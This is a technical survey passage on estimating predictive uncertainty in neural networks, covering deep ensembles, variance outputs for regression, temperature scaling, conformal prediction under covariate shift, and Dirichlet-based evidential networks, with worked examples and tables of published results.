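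Lee and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost by using bootstrap samples on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A single network classified 77.1% of the images correctly. Four networks with different random starts reached 80.7%, four with bootstrap samples reached 78.4%, and combining the two methods gave 79.0%. On ImageNet, one bootstrap ensemble was less accurate than a single network, at 55.0% against 58.9%. To test whether repeated images in the bootstrap samples caused the loss, they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with networks trained on 31,500 distinct images, about 63% of the training set. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the main cause was the missing examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also got worse results with the bootstrap, and *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) reports the same in all its experiments.

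Training networks from different random starts does not always make them disagree enough. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, tested networks that work on graphs, such as molecules or road maps. In classification, using five networks instead of one raised the likelihood of the test labels by less than 1%, compared with roughly 20% on the classic image benchmarks. The five networks had converged to nearly the same predictions.

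Using the same data for every member also hides one source of error. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) separates the error due to noise in the training labels from the error due to the random start and the order of the examples. If the variances of these errors are $\sigma^2_{\text{labels}}$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{start}}$, the average of $M$ members has an error variance of

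$$\sigma^2_{\text{labels}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{start}}}{M}$$

If noisy labels pull all five ensemble members' predictions up by 2, the members still agree closely despite their shared error. The proposed remedy is to train an ordinary deep ensemble, then repeat a small part of each member's training on new data. This keeps the accuracy and exposes some of the missing uncertainty.

### A variance output for regression

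A regression network trained to minimise squared error outputs a single number without an uncertainty estimate. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used networks that output both a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, as Nix and Weigend had proposed in 1994. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution, $\ell = \tfrac12 \ln \sigma^2(x) + (y-\mu(x))^2/(2\sigma^2(x))$ plus a constant. For a given error, this loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, so over many similar inputs the predicted variance should approach the average squared error. A softplus function, $\ln(1+e^z)$, keeps the variance positive, and a minimum of about $10^{-6}$ keeps the division numerically stable.

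The ensemble's prediction is an equal mixture of the members' normal distributions, with mean $\mu_* = \frac1M\sum_m \mu_m$ and variance

$$\sigma_*^2 = \underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric part is the average of the variances that the members predict, and the epistemic part is the variance of their means. If five members each predict a variance of 1, the aleatoric part is 1. If their means are 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11, the epistemic part is $(1+0+0+0+1)/5 = 0.4$. If their means are 4, 8, 10, 12 and 16, it is $(36+4+0+4+36)/5 = 16$.

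| Members' means | Ensemble mean | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part | Total variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 10, 10, 10, 11 | 10 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 7.7 to 12.3 |
| 4, 8, 10, 12, 16 | 10 | 1 | 16 | 17 | 1.9 to 18.1 |

The point prediction is 10 in both cases. More training data of the same kind might narrow the wide interval considerably, but would change the narrow one little.

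These intervals come from a single normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the mixture. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used this approximation because it makes quantiles easy to compute. It is harmless when the members nearly agree. When their means are far apart, the mixture has several peaks, and the normal distribution has a higher density than the mixture between them. In the wide case, its density at 14 is almost three times the mixture's.

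### The ten regression datasets again

For regression, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used the same ten datasets, small networks and 40 passes through the data as Hernández-Lobato and Adams, and trained five networks per ensemble. They also reported the root mean squared error (RMSE), which measures only the error of the point predictions. Lower is better for both scores.

| Dataset | NLL, dropout | NLL, ensemble | RMSE, dropout | RMSE, ensemble |
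|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency | 1.99 | 1.38 | 1.66 | 2.09 |
| Yacht hydrodynamics | 1.55 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 1.58 |
| Song release year | 3.59 | 3.35 | 8.85 | 8.89 |
| Boston housing | 2.46 | 2.41 | 2.97 | 3.28 |
| Concrete strength | 3.04 | 3.06 | 5.23 | 6.03 |

The ensemble had a lower NLL than dropout on eight of the ten datasets and was within 0.02 of it on the other two. Some differences, such as those on Boston housing and concrete, were much smaller than the variation between test splits. The ensemble's RMSE was higher than dropout's on eight datasets, though often only slightly. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attributed this to training on NLL instead of squared error.

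On the energy data, a single network with a variance output had an NLL of 1.61, and averaging five such networks lowered it to 1.38. More than half of the ensemble's advantage over dropout, which assumed the same noise for all inputs, therefore came from the variance output rather than from averaging. On Boston housing, however, a single such network scored 2.55, slightly worse than dropout, and only the ensemble did better.

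A common shortcut was to train several networks on squared error, without a variance output, and use the spread of their predictions as the variance. This worked badly. On the energy data, five such networks had an NLL of 9.54. On the song data, their 80% intervals contained only 20% of the outcomes, because the spread of the predictions leaves out the noise in the data. But adding a variance output does not guarantee calibration. *Interpolation of GEDI Biomass Estimates with Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which maps forest biomass, reports that the variance output substantially improved an ensemble's calibration, but the standardised errors still had a standard deviation of 1.76, where a calibrated model would have 1.

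The table's comparison with dropout is weaker evidence than it appears. Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018), in *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, trained the dropout networks for 4,000 passes instead of 40 and tuned their settings. On the energy data, the NLL fell from 1.99 to 1.21 and the RMSE from 1.66 to 0.54, both better than the ensemble's figures. The ensemble had also trained for only 40 passes, so the original table compares networks that were far from fully trained, and the new figures don't show that dropout is better. *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (2019) criticizes the benchmark itself because most of its datasets have only 4 to 16 input features and the networks have a single small layer. Rankings on such problems may be a poor guide to rankings on large image models.

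### More members on ImageNet

The ImageNet experiment used Inception, a large image classifier of the time, and varied only the number of members:

| Members | Top-1 error | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 | 0.294 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 | 0.280 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 | 0.275 |

Top-1 error is the share of images for which the highest-ranked label is wrong. Adding a second network gave roughly half of the total improvement in error, and going from five to ten added little, so five is a sensible default. Limited computing power prevented a comparison with dropout at this scale. On the digits and house numbers, ensembles had better accuracy, NLL and Brier scores than dropout when the number of networks equalled the number of dropout passes.

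### Letters, dogs and unknown classes

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tested the networks on images for which none of the known labels is correct. They trained on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and tested on NotMNIST, which contains letters in images of the same size. They computed the entropy of the predictive distribution for each test image. Entropy was low on digits for both ensembles and dropout. It rose much faster on letters for ensembles as the number of members grew, while dropout still produced entropy near zero for some letters, meaning almost complete confidence in some digit. The ensemble members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

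Letters and digits come from different collections, so a network might react to differences in style unrelated to class. Another test avoided much of this problem by splitting ImageNet into dogs, which the networks were trained on, and everything else. Adding ensemble members again improved the uncertainty estimates on the other images.

Such tests can show that one method flags unfamiliar inputs more often than another, but not that disagreement between members is responsible, because the entropy of the averaged distribution also rises if each member's own prediction becomes less confident. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, found that a single larger network can match an ensemble's behaviour on OOD data.

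### Accuracy against confidence

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tested whether confidence shows which predictions to trust. They chose a confidence threshold $\tau$, kept only predictions with confidence of at least $\tau$, and measured their accuracy. Repeating this for thresholds from 0 to 1 gives an accuracy-against-confidence curve. Their test set mixed digits with letters, and they counted every prediction for a letter as wrong.

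To illustrate the curve with invented numbers, suppose there are 1,000 digits and 1,000 letters. At a threshold of 0.9, model A keeps 950 digits, 940 of them correctly labelled, and 250 letters. Its accuracy is $940/1200 = 78\%$. Model B keeps 900 digits, 895 of them correctly labelled, and 50 letters, for an accuracy of $895/950 = 94\%$. A model calibrated on this mixture would be right at least 90% of the time at this threshold, so model A is overconfident. In the actual experiment, dropout had low accuracy even at high thresholds, and deep ensembles did much better.

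The curve is close to what a user needs because it gives the threshold required for a target accuracy, but that threshold depends on the mixture of inputs. With 100 letters instead of 1,000, and the same share of them passing the threshold, model A's accuracy would be 96%. The curve is best read alongside the share of inputs kept, which it doesn't show, because a model could look excellent by keeping very few.

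None of these experiments measured calibration on altered images of known classes, such as blurred photographs. Ovadia and colleagues did so in 2019. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues warned that even exact Bayesian averaging may not be robust to dataset shift. This averaging assumes that one of the candidate models is true, and as data accumulate it puts nearly all the weight on the best candidate. If every candidate is wrong about the new inputs, computing the posterior exactly does not help. An ensemble keeps combining its members, which can work better when none of them is right, but it is not guaranteed to be robust to shift either.

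### Training the variance output

The ensemble's higher RMSE on several regression datasets probably has a specific cause. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, traced poor mean predictions to the gradient of the Gaussian loss with respect to the mean:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\mu - y}{\sigma^2}$$

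With squared error as the loss, a point with an error of 1 has a gradient for the predicted mean ten times as large as a point with an error of 0.1. The Gaussian loss reverses this if their predicted variances are 1 and 0.01, because the gradients are then 1 and 10. Training can therefore raise the variance in a difficult region instead of improving the fit there, and the higher variance reduces that region's influence further.

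Seitzer and colleagues showed this on a sine curve with almost no noise. After ten million updates, a network trained with the Gaussian loss still missed part of the curve, whereas one trained with squared error fitted it within 100,000. In data on a sliding object, the neglected points were the most important ones, where physical interactions took place. Their remedy, $\beta$-NLL, multiplies each point's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$ and treats that factor as a constant when computing gradients, so the gradient for the mean becomes $(\mu-y)/\sigma^{2-2\beta}$. Setting $\beta=0$ gives the ordinary Gaussian loss, $\beta=1$ gives the squared-error gradient, and at the recommended $\beta=0.5$ the two example points have gradients of equal size. On the energy data, this cut the RMSE from 2.25 to 1.12 and also improved the NLL. Losses based on Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails, generally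 gave better likelihoods but less accurate means.

An older fix, the warm-up that Nix and Weigend recommended in 1994, may be enough. During the warm-up, the variance stays constant while the network learns the mean. Deep ensembles skip this step. In *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks*, Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2023) found that adding it lowered the RMSE from 2.20 to 0.85 on the energy data and from 8.87 to 1.00 on the yacht data. They also penalised the weights for the mean and the variance separately, since noise often varies more smoothly than the mean does. On the energy data this gave an RMSE of 0.47 even without a warm-up. *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2023) found sharp transitions between good and bad fits as the strength of these penalties varied.

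In *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022) went further and prevented the variance output from affecting the mean at all. They rescaled the mean's gradient to that of squared error and blocked the variance's gradient from reaching the shared layers. The mean predictions are then provably the same as those of a network without a variance output. But the variance output can use only features learned for the mean, which may leave out what determines the noise.

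If the predicted variance reflects real noise, standard statistical theory recommends giving noisy points less weight. In *Halo* (2026), a study of time-series forecasting, learning the variance with $\beta$-NLL improved the point forecasts. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), a physics study, also found that the ordinary Gaussian loss worked better than squared error. The weighting causes problems when the predicted variance is high only because the predicted mean is still wrong.

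Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, mostly did not see the problem in tests on molecules, photographs of faces and tabular data, as long as training continued until the mean had converged. They suspect that earlier studies monitored NLL and so stopped training too soon. Stopping too soon cannot explain the result on the sine curve, where ten million updates were not enough, so the problem probably depends on the data and the network.

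They did see variances shrink almost to zero. A large network can fit every training example nearly exactly, noise included, and the loss then keeps falling as the variance shrinks. In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026), which used 30 to 500 training examples, a single network's negative log-likelihood (NLL) exceeded one million at every training-set size unless the predicted standard deviation had a floor of 0.05. An ensemble of such networks would have only the spread of its means to represent uncertainty, like the squared-error ensembles whose intervals were far too narrow.

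Jordahn and colleagues found that the shrunken variances often still ranked the inputs correctly, so multiplying them all by one number, fitted on held-out data, could restore the scale. They also trained a network on squared error alone, froze it, and fitted simple variance outputs to its intermediate layers on held-out data. On most datasets this matched or beat joint training with rescaled variances, and on one molecular property it did so with only 200 held-out examples.

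## Recalibrating a trained model, 2017 to 2026

A simple way to recalibrate a network is to multiply all its predicted variances by one number fitted on held-out data. This works on a single network or an ensemble and adds almost no computation. The method became popular in deep learning after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reported that accurate classifiers of the time were far too confident.

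### Overconfident classifiers in 2017

A 2005 study found that neural networks were usually well calibrated when choosing between two classes. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, with a 110-layer residual network (ResNet) on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.165, compared with 0.049 for LeNet. Across six image datasets and four document tasks, most networks had an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10. The main exceptions were house numbers and Reuters news articles, where the networks made too few errors to be very overconfident.

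Guo and colleagues then varied one design choice at a time. ECE rose with more layers, wider layers, weaker weight decay and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers during training. Calibration kept improving as weight decay increased well past the value that gave the best accuracy. They did not claim that these choices cause overconfidence, and the pattern describes networks of that period (some recent image models are underconfident).

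Their best clue to the cause is how NLL behaves during training. Once a network labels nearly all its training examples correctly, further training lowers the training loss mainly by raising confidence. In one run on CIFAR-100, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test NLL got worse. In an invented example of how both can happen, a network labels 71% of images correctly and gives the true label a probability of 0.8 on those and 0.05 on the rest, so its NLL is 1.03. After more training it labels 73% correctly, with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.005. The NLL rises to 1.45 because the network now gives the true label a much lower probability on the images it still gets wrong.

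In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) split the loss into calibration error, which the best possible recalibration would remove, and refinement error, which would remain. For the Brier score, refinement error is uncertainty minus resolution. The two errors reach their minimum at different times during training, so stopping at the lowest validation loss is optimal for neither. Berta and colleagues recommend choosing the stopping point by the loss after temperature scaling and then recalibrating. This procedure lowered the test loss across several kinds of network and data. On this account, overconfidence is fairly harmless if suitable held-out data are available to correct it.

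### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before applying softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With logits of 4, 2 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives the ordinary probabilities, 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. A temperature of 2 halves the logits to 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The top label can't change, because the ratio of any two probabilities is

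$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = e^{(z_i - z_j)/T}$$

and this is above 1 whenever $z_i > z_j$, whatever the temperature. Accuracy therefore stays exactly the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that the entropy of each prediction rises steadily with $T$. They also trace the idea back to the statistician David Cox, who used a version of it in 1958 to test whether probabilities for binary events were calibrated.

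One fits $T$ by minimising NLL on held-out examples. Suppose a two-class network always outputs logits of 4 and 0, which give a confidence of 0.982, but only 88% of its held-out predictions are right. NLL is lowest when the confidence is 0.88, which requires $4/T = \ln(0.88/0.12) \approx 2$, so $T$ is about 2. With real data the logits vary and $T$ has to be found numerically, but the problem is convex in $1/T$, and Guo and colleagues solved it in a fraction of a second.

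The fit can go wrong when the held-out set is small. If the classifier gets every held-out example right, NLL keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, so the fit makes the classifier completely confident. Mattei and Loureiro suggest requiring $T \ge 1$ as a safeguard, although this also rules out correcting an underconfident classifier.

### Platt scaling and more flexible corrections

Platt scaling, from 1999, is a method for two classes. It replaces the single logit $z$ with $az + b$ and fits both numbers on held-out data. Temperature scaling drops $b$ and works for any number of classes. Isotonic regression fits a step function, assuming only that the corrected probability never falls as the original probability rises. It can correct more complicated errors but needs more data, and with many classes it can change the top label. Matrix scaling multiplies the whole vector of logits by a fitted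 matrix and adds a fitted vector.

Guo and colleagues compared these on held-out sets of ordinary size. Some of their ECE values are:

| Network and data | No correction | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.165 | 0.013 | 0.050 | 0.255 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.049 | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.132 |
| ResNet, bird species | 0.092 | 0.019 | 0.052 | 0.211 |
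| DenseNet, ImageNet | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.052 | did not converge |
| Averaging network, newsgroup posts | 0.080 | 0.041 | 0.055 | 0.091 |

Temperature scaling had the lowest ECE of all the methods tested in 10 of 15 combinations of network and image dataset. Matrix scaling probably failed on CIFAR-100 because it had 10,100 parameters to fit and only 5,000 held-out images. Mattei and Loureiro report that later versions of matrix scaling, with careful regularisation, perform comparably to temperature scaling. They also prove that temperature scaling is the only correction linear in the logits that never changes the top label, so a more flexible correction must be nonlinear or risk reducing accuracy.

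The corrected values in the table are probably too low because they were computed with only 15 bins, but the improvement on CIFAR-100 is much too large for this bias to account for it.

### When annotators disagree

Temperature scaling usually assumes that each held-out example has one correct label. For an ambiguous picture, that label may be the majority vote of several people. If 70% of annotators see a cat and 30% see a dog, the majority label is always "cat", so fitting to it pushes the model's confidence toward 1, even though a confidence of 0.7 would match human opinion.

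In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) compared temperatures fitted to single labels with temperatures fitted to the distribution of human labels, using two datasets. CIFAR-10H has about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. ChaosNLI has 100 judgments per item on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Dogah tested both temperatures on separate examples, computing Brier scores against the human label distributions. The temperature fitted to single labels scored worse in all nine combinations of model and data, by 0.002 to 0.134, with an average gap of 0.003 for images and 0.079 for language. The temperature fitted to human distributions was 1.26 to 3.48 times as high. Isotonic regression left similar gaps.

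The language figure probably overstates the effect of disagreement. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) explains that ChaosNLI contains only items on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed. Dogah fitted the single-label temperature on a separate validation set, so the two temperatures came from different examples. In five of the six language cases, the single-label temperature also had the higher ECE against the majority label, in one case 0.241 compared with 0.041. The ChaosNLI items are probably harder than the validation items, which is a form of dataset shift, since disagreement alone would not produce this result.

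In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) isolate annotator disagreement in a synthetic example with three clusters of points. In the middle cluster, 70% of annotators choose one class and 30% another. Fitting the temperature to majority votes gave 0.62, which raised confidence. ECE against the votes fell from 0.033 to 0.011, but ECE against labels drawn from the annotators' distribution rose from 0.063 to 0.096. On CIFAR-10H, the two ways of fitting gave temperatures of 2.03 and 3.18 for the same type of network.

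The remedy can require only one annotation per example. Tao and colleagues fitted the temperature to a randomly chosen one, and on every benchmark this worked as well as fitting it to the full distributions. It works because, over many examples, random annotations include minority opinions in the right proportions, while a majority vote discards them.

### Recalibrating quantiles in regression

Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, applied the same idea to regression. Let $F_i(y)$ be the probability that the model gives to values up to $y$ for held-out example $i$. For each level $p$, they count how often the outcome fell below the predicted $p$ quantile:

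$$R(p) = \text{share of held-out examples with } F_i(y_i) \le p$$

They smooth $R$ with isotonic regression and replace each new forecast $F(y)$ with $R(F(y))$. If only 80 of 100 outcomes fell below the predicted 95% quantile, that value becomes the 80% quantile. The new 95% quantile is further out, at the original level $p$ where $R(p) = 0.95$. If that level is 99.5% and the forecasts are normal distributions, the 95% quantile moves from $\mu + 1.64\sigma$ to $\mu + 2.58\sigma$ for every input. The correction depends only on the level, so if a network's $\sigma$ doesn't distinguish easy inputs from hard ones, recalibration won't change that.

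Kuleshov and colleagues recalibrated a dropout network on eight small datasets, which reduced its calibration error on all of them, for example from 0.096 to 0.028 on wine quality. The error is the sum of squared gaps between stated and observed levels. The recalibrated network was also better calibrated than a deep ensemble on all eight datasets. But they did not recalibrate the ensembles, so the comparison is better evidence that recalibration helps than that ensembles are poorly calibrated.

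They advise using separate data for the correction, but in these experiments they reused the training set and saw no significant overfitting. Reusing the training set would be risky with a large network that fits its training examples almost exactly, because its training errors would be tiny and the correction could narrow intervals that needed widening.

### Split conformal prediction

Quantile recalibration becomes exact only as the held-out data grow. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the 1990s, guarantees coverage with a finite number of examples and makes no assumption about the shape of the noise. The split version has four steps:

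1. Train any model $\hat\mu$ on one part of the data.
2. Compute the absolute errors $|y_i - \hat\mu(x_i)|$ on $n$ held-out examples and sort them.
3. For coverage of $1-\alpha$, take the error at position $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$ and call it $Q$.
4. For a new input $x$, predict the interval from $\hat\mu(x) - Q$ to $\hat\mu(x) + Q$.

Suppose the nine held-out errors are 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4, 1.9, 2.3 and 4.0, and the target coverage is 80%. The position is $0.8 \times 10 = 8$, so $Q$ is the eighth-smallest error, 2.3. If the model predicts 12 for a new input, the interval runs from 9.7 to 14.3.

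The proof assumes that the held-out examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any of the ten ranks among all ten errors, so it has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest. With $n$ held-out examples and no ties, coverage lies between $1-\alpha$ and $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$. This holds even for a poor model, but its large errors make the intervals wide. With nine examples and a target of 95%, the position would be 10, beyond the end of the list, and the interval would have to be infinite. A 95% target requires at least 19 held-out examples.

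These intervals have the same width for every input. One can divide each error by a predicted spread $\hat\sigma(x)$ before sorting and multiply by it afterwards, but a network that overfits its training data tends to learn a poor $\hat\sigma$. Conformalised quantile regression, from Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, avoids this by training a network to output a lower and an upper quantile directly, such as the 5% and 95% quantiles. The loss for the 95% quantile charges 19 times as much for a prediction that is too low as for one that is too high by the same amount. The held-out score is

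$$E_i = \max\{\hat q_{\text{low}}(x_i) - y_i,\; y_i - \hat q_{\text{high}}(x_i)\}$$

For a predicted interval from 10 to 14, an outcome of 15 scores 1 and an outcome of 13 scores −1. One picks $Q$ from the sorted scores as before and moves both ends of a predicted interval outward by $Q$, or inward if $Q$ is negative.

Romano and colleagues tested this on 11 datasets with a target of 90%, after rescaling the outcomes to make lengths comparable:

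| Neural network method | Average length | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, fixed width | 2.16 | 89.9% |
| Split conformal, errors divided by predicted spread | 1.81 | 90.0% |
| Quantile regression without conformal step | 1.49 | 88.5% |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 1.40 | 90.1% |

Quantile regression accounted for most of the reduction in interval length, and the conformal step corrected the coverage. Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, found that the method also typically gave tighter intervals than another way of combining quantile regression with conformal prediction.

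### What the guarantee covers

Coverage is an average over inputs, so a 90% guarantee would hold even if the intervals for the hardest 10% of patients never contained the outcome, as long as all the others did. Varying interval width with the input makes this less likely but does not rule it out. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) cites proofs that any method guaranteeing coverage at almost every input, for every data distribution, must produce intervals of infinite expected length wherever inputs vary continuously.

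The guaranteed coverage is also an average over possible held-out sets. The standard deviation of actual coverage across these sets would be about 12 percentage points with the nine errors above, and 1.3 points with 999 examples.

Both temperature scaling and conformal prediction need held-out data that resemble the data met in use. Guo and colleagues state this assumption for classifiers, and Kuleshov and colleagues state it for regression. Conformal prediction assumes that the data are exchangeable. If a camera lens gets dirty after fitting, neither method detects the change or recalibrates the model. Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that temperature scaling often failed on corrupted images.

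### Weighting for covariate shift

Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to restore the guarantee under covariate shift, when only the inputs change. Their method requires the density ratio $w(x)$, which is how much more common an input like $x$ is in use than in the held-out data. Each held-out error gets a share of the total weight,

$$\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x)}$$

and the new input's own share, $w(x)$ divided by the same total, goes to an error of infinity. $Q$ is the smallest error at which the accumulated weight reaches $1-\alpha$.

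In the example with nine errors, suppose the three largest came from a kind of input with a ratio of 2, and the other six and the new input have a ratio of 1. The total weight is $6 + 6 + 1 = 13$. The errors up to 2.3 hold only $10/13$ of the weight, or 77%, so $Q$ rises to 4.0 and the interval becomes 8 to 16. If the new input had a ratio of 4, all nine errors would hold $12/16$ of the weight, or 75%, and the interval would be infinite. An infinite interval is of little practical use, but it correctly reflects that the held-out data contain too few similar examples to support an 80% interval.

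Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 noise measurements from wing sections, using 5,000 random splits and a coverage target of 90%. Ordinary split conformal prediction covered 90.2% of outcomes without shift and 82.2% after they resampled the test inputs to create a shift. Weighting by the true ratio of test to training input densities raised coverage to 90.8%.

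In practice the ratio is unknown, but one can estimate it by training a classifier to tell held-out inputs from unlabelled inputs collected in use. If the classifier gives an input a probability $\hat p$ of coming from the new data, $\hat p/(1-\hat p)$ is proportional to the ratio, and the constant cancels in the weights. On the wing data, estimated ratios gave 91.0% coverage. Those inputs had only five features, though, and Tibshirani and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio is difficult to estimate in high dimensions. The problem may be worse for images, because a good classifier could tell blurred photographs from sharp ones almost perfectly. That would push $\hat p$ towards 1 for every new image and make the intervals infinite.

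Uneven weights also reduce the amount of useful data. A common estimate of the effective number of examples is $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$, which is 8 for the nine examples above but can be far smaller when a few inputs carry most of the weight. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) calls weighting the standard tool for covariate shift and gives an example in which the ratio is about 21 in one region and close to 1 everywhere else. If a coverage bound for one particular held-out set scales with the largest ratio, it would be as loose as if that set were about 21 times smaller. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends weighting to changes in how common each label is. If the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, reweighting the old errors by input can't restore the guarantee, and new labelled data are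 needed.

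## Evidential networks, 2018 to 2020

Deep ensembles can flag unfamiliar inputs but run several networks for every prediction. Recalibration needs little extra computation, but it usually applies the same correction to familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Between 2018 and 2020, several groups tried to get both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty from a single pass through one network. Their evidential networks output the parameters of a second-order distribution, a probability distribution over predictive distributions. An evidential network describes this whole distribution with a formula, whereas a five-member ensemble amounts to five samples from it.

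### The Dirichlet distribution

With three classes, every possible predictive distribution is a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty in one class, and the centre for equal probabilities. The Dirichlet distribution spreads probability over this triangle. For $K$ classes, its density at the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$ is

$$\mathrm{Dir}(p;\alpha) = \frac{\Gamma(S)}{\prod_k \Gamma(\alpha_k)} \prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k^{\alpha_k-1}, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k$$

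where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to all positive numbers. The average probability of class $k$ is $\bar p_k = \alpha_k/S$, and its variance is $\bar p_k(1-\bar p_k)/(S+1)$, so a larger $S$ means a sharper distribution. The parameters behave like counts. One starts with 1 for each class, which makes all points in the triangle equally likely, and adds 1 for every observed example of a class.

| Parameters | Shape | Average prediction | Total entropy | Mutual information |
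|---|---|---|---|---|
| (98, 1, 1) | Sharp peak near one corner | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.16 bits | 0.01 bits |
| (50, 50, 50) | Sharp peak in the centre | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 1.58 bits | 0.01 bits |
| (1, 1, 1) | Flat | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 1.58 bits | 0.38 bits |

The sharp central distribution describes an input known to be ambiguous, and the flat one an input about which nothing is known. Both give the same average prediction, but the entropy split used for ensembles distinguishes them, and for a Dirichlet it can be computed without sampling. The average entropy is $\sum_k \bar p_k\,[\psi(S+1)-\psi(\alpha_k+1)]$, where $\psi$ is the derivative of $\ln\Gamma$.

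Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021), in *Prior and Posterior Networks*, illustrate the idea with petal measurements from three species of iris and a test point far from all three groups. Most predictions from an ensemble of 50 networks still favoured two of the species, while an evidential network gave a nearly flat Dirichlet. Ulmer et al. caution that ordinary training does not optimise for such Dirichlet shapes. The methods of this period differ mainly in how they are designed to enforce them.

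### Prior Networks and chosen unfamiliar data

Malinin and Gales (2018) point out in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* that an ordinary classifier already comes close to producing a Dirichlet distribution. Setting $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$, where $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$, makes the mean of the Dirichlet equal to the softmax output. But adding 2 to every logit multiplies every $\alpha_k$ by about 7.4 and leaves the softmax output unchanged. The usual loss depends only on the softmax output, so it does not constrain the sum $S = \sum_k \alpha_k$.

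A Prior Network's loss also determines $S$. The network is trained on familiar inputs and on inputs chosen to represent unfamiliar data. For both, the loss is the KL divergence between a target Dirichlet and the network's output. The target for familiar inputs has a sharp peak near the corner of the correct class, with $S$ set by hand, for example to 100. The target for unfamiliar inputs is flat. Malinin and Gales used CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data for a network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. For handwritten digits, they generated synthetic images near the edge of the digit data.

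They then tested the CIFAR-10 network on three other image collections. It separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.985, compared with 0.908 for an ordinary network and 0.906 for Monte Carlo dropout. The corresponding figures were 0.946, 0.887 and 0.892 for TinyImageNet, whose images look more like those in CIFAR-10. These results supported the claim that Prior Networks detect unfamiliar inputs better than earlier methods, but the comparison did not include a deep ensemble.

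Malinin and Gales also tested whether the network could distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. They added strong noise to the digits during both training and testing, and used characters from other alphabets as unfamiliar inputs. Entropy was then high for both kinds of image, and the ordinary network's AUROC fell from 0.988 to 0.584. The Prior Network still reached 0.998 when they scored inputs by differential entropy, which measures how flat the Dirichlet density is. But when they used mutual information instead, its AUROC was 0.223, meaning that the noisy digits usually scored as more unfamiliar than the foreign characters.

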